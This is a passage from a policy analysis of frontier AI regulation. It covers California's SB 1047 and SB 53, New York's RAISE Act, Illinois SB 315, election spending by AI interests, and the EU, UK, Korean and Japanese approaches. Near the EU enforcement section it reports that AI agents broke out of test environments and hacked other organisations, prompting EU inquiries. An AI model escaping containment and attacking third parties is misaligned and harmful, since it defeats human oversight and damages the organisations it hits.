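a day, and would pass 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. But tokens processed for customers reveal little about training. A developer could train a very large model and pay no token tax on it until it had users.

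### Why tax offices have not taken on the task

None of the token or compute taxes in Bloomberg Government's survey had got beyond a proposal, so developers do not have to state their compute on any tax return. Governments can also tax AI companies without measuring computation. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, another think tank, would extend value-added tax to digital services that it does not yet cover, which would require sales figures but no token counts. Customs offices also lack data on compute use, since they record chips that cross a border but learn little about how they are used afterwards.

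The small number of developers also makes a tax office less useful. Tax offices are very good at handling returns from millions of people and companies, but New York needs to register perhaps a dozen developers. The US Commerce Department needed only a list of companies and a questionnaire for a group that small.

Having a tax office also cannot explain why some governments have adopted frontier AI rules and others have not, because every government in this comparison has one. Governments could differ in their willingness to use their tax offices for this purpose, but so far none has shown any willingness.

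China probably has the most of what such a scheme would need. Internet platforms there already have to send tax-related information to the authorities. In September 2025 the tax administration, the industry ministry and the internet regulator jointly issued a notice on penalties connected with those reports, according to a list of new rules by the law firm Han Kun (2026). The three bodies therefore already work together on third-party reporting, though for tax rather than compute.

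Some Chinese officials also collect records of compute by subsidizing it. Shanghai's 2026 subsidies cover part of the cost of renting computing power to develop or use AI models, and separate vouchers help pay for access to other companies' models. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) allows the company that rents the computing power to apply itself, or the provider to apply through a city platform. Unlike a tax, the subsidy gives companies a reason to report the computing power they rent, but also a reason to exaggerate it. The subsidy excludes computing power rented from an affiliated company, which makes false claims harder but also means that the city learns nothing this way about a developer that trains on its own machines.

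## How industry opposition changed the state bills

Cost and the reuse of existing agencies explain little about which governments adopt frontier rules, so the next explanation to test is industry opposition. AI companies and their investors would pay nearly all the costs of such a rule, while everybody would benefit from a lower chance of disaster. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. His argument would imply that many governments have no frontier rule because the industry has blocked it.

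Suppose a rule costs each of ten companies $5 million a year and is worth $2 a year to each of California's 39 million residents. The residents gain $78 million and the companies lose $50 million, so the state is better off with the rule. But each company could reasonably spend up to $5 million a year fighting it, while hardly any resident would write a letter to gain $2.

According to the argument, a bill will fail if the industry is united against it, unless someone organises the people who would benefit. Parts of the industry fought four frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois. One failed and three became law, two of them after lawmakers had weakened them considerably.

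### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than any existing state frontier AI law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarises them in its analysis of SB 53. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to set up cybersecurity safeguards, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and operators of computing clusters would have had to evaluate whether customers meant to train a covered model.

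A new Board of Frontier Models, inside the state's Government Operations Agency, would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the law's scope by regulation. Developers would not have needed the board's approval to release a model, so this was not licensing, but a developer that misjudged the risk would have broken the law.

If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least $10 million.

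The prospect of California's AI safety bill becoming law led the tech industry to lobby intensely, according to Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill that the tech industry called*. The bill would have set a de facto national standard. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, however, and Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the benefits likely outweighed the costs.

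Both houses of the legislature passed the bill despite the industry's campaign against it, but the governor vetoed it.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. But he remained open to state regulation, writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

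In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two tech trade associations recalled that they had also made the complaint about smaller models against SB 1047. Newsom and the opponents agreed on this point, but he could have reached that view without them. He later signed SB 53 despite the same objection, so he probably vetoed SB 1047 more for how much it demanded than for which models it covered.

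### How SB 53 lost its audits

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a working group of experts to propose a different approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers report serious incidents and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that the state strengthen whistleblower protections. It also favoured independent evaluation of developers' safety practices and advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what older technologies such as search engines already make possible.

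Senator Wiener wrote these recommendations into SB 53. The July 2025 text required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The auditor would report on whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol and send the Attorney General a summary. Fines could reach $10 million, depending on the danger and whether the developer had knowingly broken the law. The Attorney General could also change the definition of a large developer by regulation.

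The 5 September amendments removed all of this. The Privacy and Consumer Protection committee wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence of industry influence. The table compares the three versions.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 text | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Revenue over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million |
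| Safety plan | Needed before training; must include a full shutdown | Developer writes, follows and publishes its own | Developer writes, follows and publishes its own |
| Models with unreasonable risk | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Changes to the law's scope | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
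| Computing clusters | Operators evaluate customers | No duty | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The September amendments also made several smaller concessions. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. They send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm. A false statement about risk stopped being a violation if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. Contractors, including outside auditors and red-teamers, lost their whistleblower protection. The amendments also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

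The working group's report cannot explain the removal of the audits or the higher revenue threshold, because it favoured independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size. It better explains the earlier change from SB 1047's safety mandates to SB 53's disclosure duties. Experts and the veto apparently led Wiener to make that change, and business opposition then reduced what developers had to disclose and what they risked if they didn't. Legislators may also have cut the bill to avoid a second veto, and it is hard to separate that motive from the companies' influence.

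The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September by a provisional count of 45 to 7, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The Senate had voted 37 to 0 in May, before the working group reported, so that vote is weak evidence of support for the later text.

The trade associations still wanted changes. In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected to the regular summaries of internal risks, which they called unnecessary and a possible target for criminals and foreign adversaries. The Chamber of Progress, another tech association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that the bill could drive AI development out of the state. It also criticized a $100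 million compute-cost test that is not in the final text.

Some of the opponents' requests conflicted, so lawmakers could hardly satisfy them all. In the joint letter, opponents complained that most of the duties excluded small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. The Chamber of Progress, however, worried that the paperwork would burden start-ups.

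SB 53 also had organised supporters. Three advocacy groups (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored it, and dozens of other organisations, including labour unions and child-safety groups, endorsed it. Olson's argument allows for such groups, but they make the industry's advantage smaller than the example with the $2 benefit suggests, because a few full-time advocates can speak for millions of people who would not organise on their own.

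Anthropic supported SB 53 too. In its letter, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety work to get ahead. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

### What New York gave up and what it added

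New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through California's. Like SB 53, it required a safety framework and incident reports, but it would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train.

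Governor Hochul negotiated changes to the bill before she signed it in December, and the legislature enacted them in March 2026.

New York weakened the RAISE Act by dropping the release ban and cutting the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts. California had already cut SB 53's top fine by the same proportion.

New York's law also adopted much of California's SB 53, including its revenue threshold and the documents that developers must publish. A company that already complies with SB 53 can reuse most of its work in New York, but it still has to meet the 72-hour deadline, which remained in the bill after the negotiations.

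Finally, New York added requirements that California doesn't have. Large developers must register, pay for the office that supervises them, and follow any rules it writes. These requirements are hard to explain as concessions to the industry, because they were not in the June bill and they create new costs for companies.

The weakening of New York's bill lowered costs for companies, but there is less evidence that industry pressure caused it than in California, where a legislative committee said so. Newsday (2026) reports that Bores's bill angered the tech industry enough for a political group to campaign against him. This shows that the industry disliked the bill, but not what Hochul changed at its request. She may also have wanted to match California regardless of industry pressure, since companies and officials both find it easier to work with one set of definitions.

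### How Illinois brought the audits back

In May 2026, the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and the Senate passed it almost unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The bill requires independent audits, which California had dropped from SB 53 eight months earlier. The Illinois audits will start in 2028, two years before California's would have. Developers must publish a redacted summary and send the full report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

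TechNet objected to the audits here as well, telling lawmakers that the audits would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). But Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, and OpenAI endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the House voted, OpenAI also published a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of all three states.

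Illinois therefore suggests that industry opposition does not always weaken a bill. The best explanation is that the industry had split. Two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits backed the bill, while a trade association opposed it. OpenAI's endorsement left legislators with little reason to fear being accused of ruining the company.

The audits were also easier for companies to accept than they may sound. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a company whose framework requires little can pass without doing much. By contrast, SB 1047's board would have set standards for auditors to use.

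OpenAI's endorsement is still surprising. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the company generally wants only the federal government to regulate AI. Perhaps it saw matching state laws as the next best option. It said that the three states were "beginning to create a de facto national framework", and Illinois lawmakers estimate that these states together account for about 40% of the American AI market. For such a company, a third state law is much better if it largely copies the first two. The timing may also have mattered, because Illinois lawmakers voted soon after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model.

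### Election spending for and against such rules

Investors and executives who wanted lighter regulation also turned to elections. In August 2025, they launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on federal races). It favours a single national approach to AI regulation. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, together with Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

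The group's official filings show less money than its announcements. It planned to spend up to $125 million in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, according to filings described in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the group had $31.5 million left at the end of June 2026, after transferring $20 million to two affiliates.

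Supporters of stricter rules had as much money to spend. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February to Public First, a rival network. The network's nonprofit arm later reached $80 million raised, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* covers the two sides' results.

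| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often (85% against 59%), but this is weak evidence of its influence. It spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Some of its winners also may not share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation.

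The group's best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent over $8 million against him, according to federal records that Scripps News reviewed. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher.

This money probably did not decide the race. Bores's AI supporters outspent his AI opponents by almost two to one. A group backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman. Voters also did not choose an opponent of AI regulation, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against treating the result as a simple win for AI money.

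Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Illinois provides a partial test. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May, when the campaign against Bores was well under way, and Governor Pritzker signed it less than two weeks after Bores lost. In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The results for Bores, Wiener and Rutinel give state legislators about as much reason to sponsor an AI bill as to avoid one.

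Other spending by opponents of regulation did badly. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future's Republican arm and a related group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a losing Senate candidate in South Carolina. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Both networks then mostly stayed out of close contests in November. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

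This spending also came too late to explain most of the changes to the state bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 nearly a year before Leading the Future existed, and the group had just launched when California removed SB 53's audits. Nearly all the candidates it is known to have backed ran for Congress rather than state legislatures. Meta's plans focus more directly on state legislators. It set aside $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for another group that works on state races, but it is unclear how much of this money it has spent or what the spending has achieved.

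### Influence on the detailed rules

Companies get another chance to influence a law when an agency writes the detailed rules. New York's new office can write such rules. The July text of SB 53 would have given California's Attorney General a narrower rulemaking power, but that power was removed, so companies there mostly have to watch the legislature.

Research on federal agencies gives some idea of what to expect. Federal agencies normally have to invite and consider public comments when they propose a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies flood regulators with technical material, which would make officials depend on them. The study covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. The researchers used a language model to find the sources each comment cites, and tested it against passages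 they had labelled by hand.

The study found little sign of such flooding. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is reassuring, but the study measures what people sent to the agencies, not whether the agencies changed anything in response. It also counts trade associations separately from businesses, and trade associations led much of the opposition in California and Illinois. Companies can also lobby in private meetings, which leave no comments to count.

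Older studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues, including work by Susan Yackee, found that businesses disproportionately influence final federal rules. A study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently so that the rule will stand up in court.

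None of this research covers state legislatures, where lawmakers do not have to answer every comment or publish their reasons. The written record on SB 53 is unusual because the committee analysis lists the changes, describes them as responses to opposition, and includes what the opponents still wanted. This is better evidence of influence than a match between a law and an industry's wishes, which can happen by chance.

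### Whether opposition blocks rules or changes them

Industry opposition has not reliably blocked frontier AI laws in the states where it fought them. It blocked one bill in California, but the state adopted a narrower one a year later. New York and Illinois passed laws at their first serious attempt. These cases show that the industry usually cannot stop a bill once it has a determined sponsor and organised support. Opposition may be more effective before anyone introduces a bill, because a legislator who expects a hard and expensive fight can work on something else. The three states can't rule this out, because a bill that is never introduced leaves no record of a vote or veto.

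There is much better evidence that opposition changes what a law contains. Lawmakers removed SB 53's audit requirement and cut its top fine by 90% after business groups objected. New York also cut its fines by 90%. Neither state's final law bans the release of dangerous models, as SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill would have. A $1 million fine would matter little to a company that spends $1 billion training a model, though the bad publicity might well matter.

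A third possibility is that the largest developers came to want these laws. Anthropic's explanation is that the laws mostly require what the leading developers already do, so compliance costs them little, and a common rule stops a competitor from saving money by doing less. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting its position this way, but OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is some evidence for the same explanation. It is also more plausible here than the motive economists often suspect, that big companies support regulation because it hurts smaller rivals. These laws spare small developers most of the duties, which trade associations complained about.

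These accounts are consistent if the order of events matters. Companies fought SB 1047 when it would have imposed new duties and large penalties. Opposition and the veto reduced the next bill to roughly what companies already did, and Anthropic endorsed it. Once the leading companies were complying with that law, similar bills elsewhere required little more of them, and Illinois could add an audit without losing their support. But the Illinois audits go beyond California's requirements, so this explanation works only if companies expected the audits to be easy or thought they would gain more by backing the bill than by fighting it.

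Industry opposition appears to be a poor predictor of whether a state adopts a frontier law but a good predictor of what the law requires. The pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts could test this. If either state passed a law with SB 1047's release ban or its percentage-based penalties over the objections of OpenAI and Anthropic, opposition would have mattered less there than it did in California. If either bill failed even though both companies supported it, something other than opposition from them would have to explain the failure.

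## Domestic AI companies and the fear of losing investment

While California was debating SB 53, a trade association warned that the bill could drive AI development out of the state. A government may worry about this even without lobbying, because AI companies bring jobs, tax revenue and data centres. On this argument, governments that host AI companies, or hope to, avoid rules that might drive them away. Governments that mainly import models have little to lose by regulating, since the companies that pay for compliance are abroad.

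The timing gives the argument some support. CSIS describes how international AI summits shifted their focus from safety in 2023 to sovereignty, investment and adoption, and fewer governments talked about binding rules as they began competing for data centres. But California regulated the AI companies based there, so the argument needs to be tested on other governments.

### What Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act require

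The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for AI models on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies criteria from an annex to the Act, such as the model's size and its number of business users in the EU. The Commission says that how independently a model can act and which tools it can use may also be decisive.

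Under the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission from when it learns that its model will reach the threshold. It usually learns this well before the model reaches the threshold, because it chooses the size of the model and training data in advance. If it decides on 1 March on a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if the run does not pass 10^25 FLOP until June.

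A developer can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties apply until the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer that delayed its safety work while waiting would already be in breach.

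If a developer fails to notify the Commission, it can still designate the model once it finds out. A developer can ask for a designated model to be reassessed after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must keep its public list of these models up to date while protecting trade secrets.

Developers of listed models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. According to METR, the reporting deadline under the voluntary Code of Practice depends on the harm. A developer has two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five days after a major security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days after a death.

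### How the model rules survived in 2023

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use, for instance in hiring or medical devices, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for such models in June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

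In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model and would face no penalties at first. The Act would still regulate how companies used AI.

France and Germany provide some of the best evidence that domestic companies influence whether governments regulate frontier AI. France had Mistral AI, a Paris start-up whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both companies lobbied against the rules for AI models, and their governments hoped they would become European rivals to OpenAI.

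The three governments could not block the Act by themselves. They represented about 47% of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block a law in the Council, but a blocking minority also needs at least four member states. A fourth would not have been hard to find, so the other negotiators had good reason to make concessions.

Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The three governments got part of what they wanted. Developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied, and most open-source models were exempt from the documentation duties. The heaviest duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. At the time, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had passed that threshold, and no European company had developed any of them.

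Ambassadors from all 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. *Procedure* (2024) reproduces the notification article from that version, and the wording has hardly changed since. The article already included the two-week deadline and the right to contest the classification.

The threshold did not protect European developers for long. In July 2024, Mistral released Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. By the usual formula, it would reach the threshold after

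10^25 / (6 × 1.23 × 10^11) ≈ 13.6 trillion training tokens,

which is slightly less than leading models used at the time. Mistral has not published the number of tokens, so it is unclear whether this model crossed the threshold. But a European company that wants to compete at the frontier can't expect to stay below it.

### Notifications and enforcement since August 2026

There appears to be no public count of developers' notifications. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports only that the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025 and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Public lists of models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP are a poor substitute, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and some listed models may not be on sale in the EU.

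The Commission also cannot easily check whether it has received every notice it should. In November 2026, three non-profit groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, according to a summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

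The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office used these powers on 24 August to send developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their safety duties.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission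 therefore did not spare European companies altogether, though the second set concerned copyright and transparency more than catastrophic risk.

If a company's answers are not good enough, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model and demand access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

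The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026 and hacked other organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for such companies to get their models under control, and noted that the Commission could restrict or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

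In October, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU, and later sent follow-up questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission is planning formal proceedings but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

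It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it does, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or testing before they go on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

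The official's reading seems hard to reconcile with the text, because an escape does not put a model on the market. The Commission has better arguments. Its guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the companies challenge the Commission's reading, the Court of Justice will make the final decision.

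Fear of economic harm has more clearly affected enforcement of the EU AI Act than its adoption. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that worries about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation. The Commission's leaders were undecided about regulating further because it could be costly if other countries did not follow. A staff shortage also held back enforcement, and only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

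The EU has also delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in employment or medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028, but its rules for AI models became enforceable on time, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the model rules fall mostly on American companies. This difference fits the argument, but the European Commission says it delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies need to comply with them were late. Both reasons probably contributed.

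### How a large market binds foreign companies

A company's threat to relocate is stronger when a law covers only companies with a head office in the country, because the company can escape the law by moving. The EU's AI Act covers models placed on the EU market, wherever their developers are based, so a company that moved from Paris to San Francisco would keep the same duties unless it gave up its European customers. METR notes that Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice but must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

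Placing a model on the market includes offering it through downloads, cloud services or an API (which lets other companies' software use the model). Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact.

Leaving the EU market would be expensive for an AI developer, because the EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy residents. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, 15% of it in the EU, and spends $30 million a year complying with the AI Act. Compliance then costs 1% of its $3 billion in EU revenue. The maximum fine would be 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million. The developer would therefore rather comply than risk the fine, but it would risk the fine before giving up the EU market.

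In a country that provided only $60 million of the same company's revenue, the same $30 million would take half of that revenue. A small country can't make such demands unless it accepts documents that the company has already written for someone else. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's ability to set standards for foreign companies the "Brussels effect". Safety work on AI models strengthens this effect, because a developer can test a model once and use the results in every country where it sells the model.

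Market size better explains how the EU can regulate foreign developers than why it chose to. The US federal government also oversees a large market, and Japan's market is bigger than South Korea's.

### The UK's promised bill

The UK fits the argument best of the governments compared here. Google DeepMind is based there, and UK governments have wanted the country to be a centre of AI for years. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

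In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After it won the election, the Labour government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, that it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but the speech did not list a specific bill. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within a year and would turn developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

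In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish a bill before Christmas but had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. One of its Labour sources said ministers were reluctant to make the UK less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle had publicly given a different reason. He wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and it would have to wait for a later parliamentary session. By December 2026, almost two and a half years after the King's Speech, the UK still had no law on frontier models.

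The Guardian's report is the most direct evidence that fear of losing companies delayed a frontier law, but its sources were anonymous, and they cited relations with Trump as well as investment. Copyright was also a real obstacle, since musicians, writers and the House of Lords fought the government over it for much of 2025. But a narrow bill on frontier models could have avoided that dispute, so the government's decision to combine the two subjects suggests it did not consider the frontier bill urgent.

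The AI Security Institute also made a law seem less necessary. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and in late 2024 it tested one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Ministers therefore learn much of what they would learn from a reporting law, and sometimes more, because officials can examine the model itself. But the institute can't require a company to hand over a model, which Kyle's original plan was meant to change.

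A reporting law probably would not have driven DeepMind out of London. Google already has to notify the European Commission about the same models, so it could have sent much the same information to a British office. Ministers may have worried more about how investors in data centres and start-ups would interpret the law. In September 2025, American technology companies pledged to invest £31 billion in the UK, but nobody can tell how much of that depended on the absence of a bill.

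### South Korea's high threshold

Having domestic AI developers does not always stop a government from adopting frontier rules. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 with almost no opposition, although the country has several developers, including Naver, LG and SK Telecom, and its government pays for computing power to help them catch up with American companies.

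A developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce the model's risks and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The implementing decree adds criteria to the compute threshold, including that the model uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect in January 2026, officials reportedly said that no existing model met all the criteria.

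Korean developers are a long way below this threshold. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

about one eleventh of the Korean threshold. So the government could adopt a frontier rule whose costs would fall on foreign companies first, if they fell on anyone. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in South Korea.

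The penalties are light even for companies that the Act covers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that neglects its safety duties faces this fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027.

The rest of the Act also helps explain why it passed easily. Much of it promotes the industry by supporting data centres, training data and research, so legislators could vote for the safety duties as part of a law to help Korean AI companies.

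A government with domestic AI developers can still adopt a compute rule if it sets the threshold above the compute they use, as South Korea did. The EU did the same in December 2023, when no European model was known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. But the South Korean government also accepted some burden on its own industry. Korean start-ups have complained about other parts of the AI Basic Act, such as its duties to label AI-generated content, which apply even to companies that train only small models.

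### Japan's reliance on cooperation

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, contains no compute threshold, filing requirements or fines. This is a problem for the other half of the argument. Japan has some developers, but people and companies there mostly use foreign models, so it should be able to regulate frontier developers without losing much investment.

The Act asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then give the companies guidance and advice. A cabinet-level body led by the prime minister coordinates policy. The government is relying on companies wanting to protect their reputations and stay on good terms with ministries, a common way of regulating business in Japan.

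Ministers have said they want Japan to be the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI. This fits the claim that governments avoid rules if they hope to attract companies, but South Korea also hopes to attract them and adopted a rule. Japan's preference for informal guidance, which long predates AI, probably explains more of the difference between the two countries.

### Canada and India

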